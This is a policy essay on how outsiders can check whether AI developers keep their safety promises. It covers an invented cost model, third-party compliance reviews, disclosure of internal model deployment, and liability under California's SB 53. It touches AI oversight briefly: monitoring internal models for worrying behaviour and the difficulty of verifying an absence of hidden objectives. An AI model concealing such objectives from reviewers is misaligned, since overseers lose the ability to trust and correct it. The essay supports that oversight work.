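The other important difference is that a developer's employees understand the technology, many care about its risks, and they can tell when a public statement is misleading. But they may not feel free to say so, and staff who fear for their jobs are less useful as a check. After OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*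 (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said the three had broken rules on sensitive information.

### Two invented developers

Unlike the listed companies in the earlier cost model, an AI developer can also rewrite its promise, at a cost of R. As before, p is the chance of exposure and L is the resulting loss.

Suppose two developers have each promised outside testers four weeks with every new model. One is the leader, which is large and closely watched, and the other is a small newcomer that copied its framework from others. The costs below are invented and scaled to each company's size, so a cost of 100 is equally serious for both.

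| Choice | Leader | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Comply in substance (S) | 60 | 150 |
| Comply in form only (F + pL) | 10 + 0.3 × 400 = 130 | 10 + 0.05 × 100 = **15** |
| Depart and explain (E + D) | 10 + 60 = 70 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Rewrite the promise (R) | **30** | 20 |

The leader rewrites the promise and the newcomer ticks the box. If rewriting were impossible, the leader would give the testers their four weeks.

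Suppose outside reviews raise the chance of exposure to 0.5 for both. The leader still rewrites. The newcomer's loss from ticking the box is now 60, so it rewrites too. Suppose instead that developers have to defend any weakening in public before it takes effect, which raises R to 80 for the leader and 40 for the newcomer. The leader then complies, but the newcomer keeps ticking the box. It takes both changes for the leader to comply and the newcomer to explain openly that it can't manage four weeks.

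Most of the leader's S is the cost of delay, so S might rise above 70 if a rival were about to release a better model. The leader would then depart from its promise and explain. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports a similar argument by Jonas Schuett, that the high cost of pausing development creates strong incentives for superficial compliance.

Checkability matters even more, because being large and closely watched helps only where outsiders can check the promise. If the promise concerned something nobody could verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives, p might be 0.02. The leader would then lose just 18 by complying in form only, less than by any other choice.

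### Third-party compliance reviews

In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but does not judge whether the framework is good enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues, who set out how one could work.

The reviewer or the company turns each commitment into an objective, then into specific controls. In one example, the objective is that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) should stay accurate after the model's release. The controls might include naming two employees to monitor the safety case and holding a meeting about it after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and reports any that the company has not carried out.

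This would catch many untrue claims about process. Homewood and colleagues also cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. But the company could hold every meeting and discuss nothing of substance, which would be hollow compliance. Homewood and colleagues warn that the review may itself become a box-ticking exercise if a promise is vague enough to allow almost anything.

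The proposals vary greatly in strength. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm looks only at high-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes. The company announces that a review took place, so readers would learn very little, and it delays nothing regardless of the findings. In the comprehensive version, technical experts join the accountants, examine internal systems and interview staff. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain releases or other work until it complies in key areas.

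Even the comprehensive version suggests a review every twelve months, which now looks slow. Homewood and colleagues also discuss reviews triggered by a new model or a serious incident, which suit a fast industry better. If staff behave better when reviewers are around, that is a weakness of audits in general, but it helps when the review comes just before a release. However, developers are likely to resist any review that might delay a release.

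Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence a review deserves. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, reviewers rely heavily on what the company gives them. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. At that level, reviewers would see more non-public information and examine the whole company. Reviewers could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

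Reviewers also have to be independent. Bangladeshi companies chose their own certifiers, and AI developers mostly do the same. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The two already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

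OpenAI's agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research has better terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

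California's new law on auditors addresses some of these conflicts. Mondaq reports that auditors who check compliance with state law may not have interests that could reasonably impair their objectivity, or evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past year. These rules might disqualify a large business partner from serving as auditor, depending on how the state interprets them.

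### Disclosing internal use

A developer may use a model internally for months, to write code or train a successor, before it owes the public a model report. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of such models changes significantly. They list questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and give priority to four:

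- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process for its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most promising, because its answer is a number that readers can check against a promise, as they could with pensions and share buybacks. A developer could answer the question about safeguards with a paragraph of boilerplate. The developer could also game the number by having experts approve changes without really reading them, which is why the question about methods matters.

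Charnock and colleagues suggest that large developers publish redacted versions of the summaries they already send to California, which should cost little extra. The developers would share sensitive details only with regulators and trusted evaluators.

They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later hold the written record against them. This seems too optimistic, because a record deters false statements only if somebody is likely to compare it with the facts. Companies in Italy and Britain also left a written record, and many still claimed compliance they could not support.

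### Liability for false statements

SB 53's ban on misleading statements should apply fairly well to claims about process, such as who tested a model and for how long. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the largest developers. It equals about fifteen minutes of Anthropic's revenue, which was $35 billion in the year to September 2026. Bad publicity would probably hurt more. Investors in a listed company can also sue over materially misleading statements, and their losses could be much larger than the penalty.

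Enforcement depends on someone finding the falsehood. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, warns that without third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This is plausible because the attorney general does not routinely see what happens inside a developer.

Liability can also make disclosures vaguer, because vague statements are hard to prove false. Lawyers will prefer "we tested the model extensively" to "we tested the model for 300 hours". The ban on false statements therefore works best alongside a minimum level of detail, which SB 53 does not set.

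Under one of California's new laws, an audit can help a developer limit its liability for AI harms, according to Mondaq. This gives companies a reason to seek an audit without forcing them to, but also a reason to look for a lenient auditor, so the rules on auditor independence have to work.

### The case against heavy verification

Every reviewer with access to a developer's secrets is another person who could leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A stolen model could do more harm than an inaccurate report. Some information could also help competitors go faster, as Anthropic argued in defence of its redactions. Companies can reduce the risk of leaks, but not remove it, by letting reviewers read documents only on site and recording what they open.

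Cost is a weaker objection for the leading developers, which can afford the audit fees, than for newcomers. Requiring an expensive annual audit of every developer might protect the largest companies from competition. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that any intervention should be cheap or clearly useful even if the feared risks never arise, and should not put more cautious developers at a disadvantage. Voluntary reviews do put them at a disadvantage, because a developer that accepts them bears costs that a less careful rival avoids. Fist and colleagues still want governments and the public to see more of how developers automate AI research, so it is possible to be wary of regulation and support disclosure about internal use.

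A month's review before each release would also keep useful models from customers and might delay a version that fixes a safety problem. Different rules in different places would add to the burden. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, so not all developers share the objection.

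The shortage of reviewers may be the hardest problem to solve. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, whose funding, access and reporting lines are unsettled. METR has six people with employee-level access at Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell compared them with the teams of examiners who work permanently inside large banks. His firm sells security services, but the ratio of reviewers to employees supports his point.

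The supply of qualified evaluators will not grow quickly. Homewood and colleagues note that the big accounting firms know a lot about compliance and little about frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people give high priority to risks from AI. If evaluators must also be politically acceptable, the pool will shrink further.

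These objections are strongest against a full audit of every model, and weaker against checking a few important promises in depth, if the reviewer chooses which ones and doesn't tell the developer in advance. Six people can find out whether testers received the four weeks they were promised, and whether human experts reviewed as many changes to the training process as the company reported. They can do this without publishing anything that would help a competitor.
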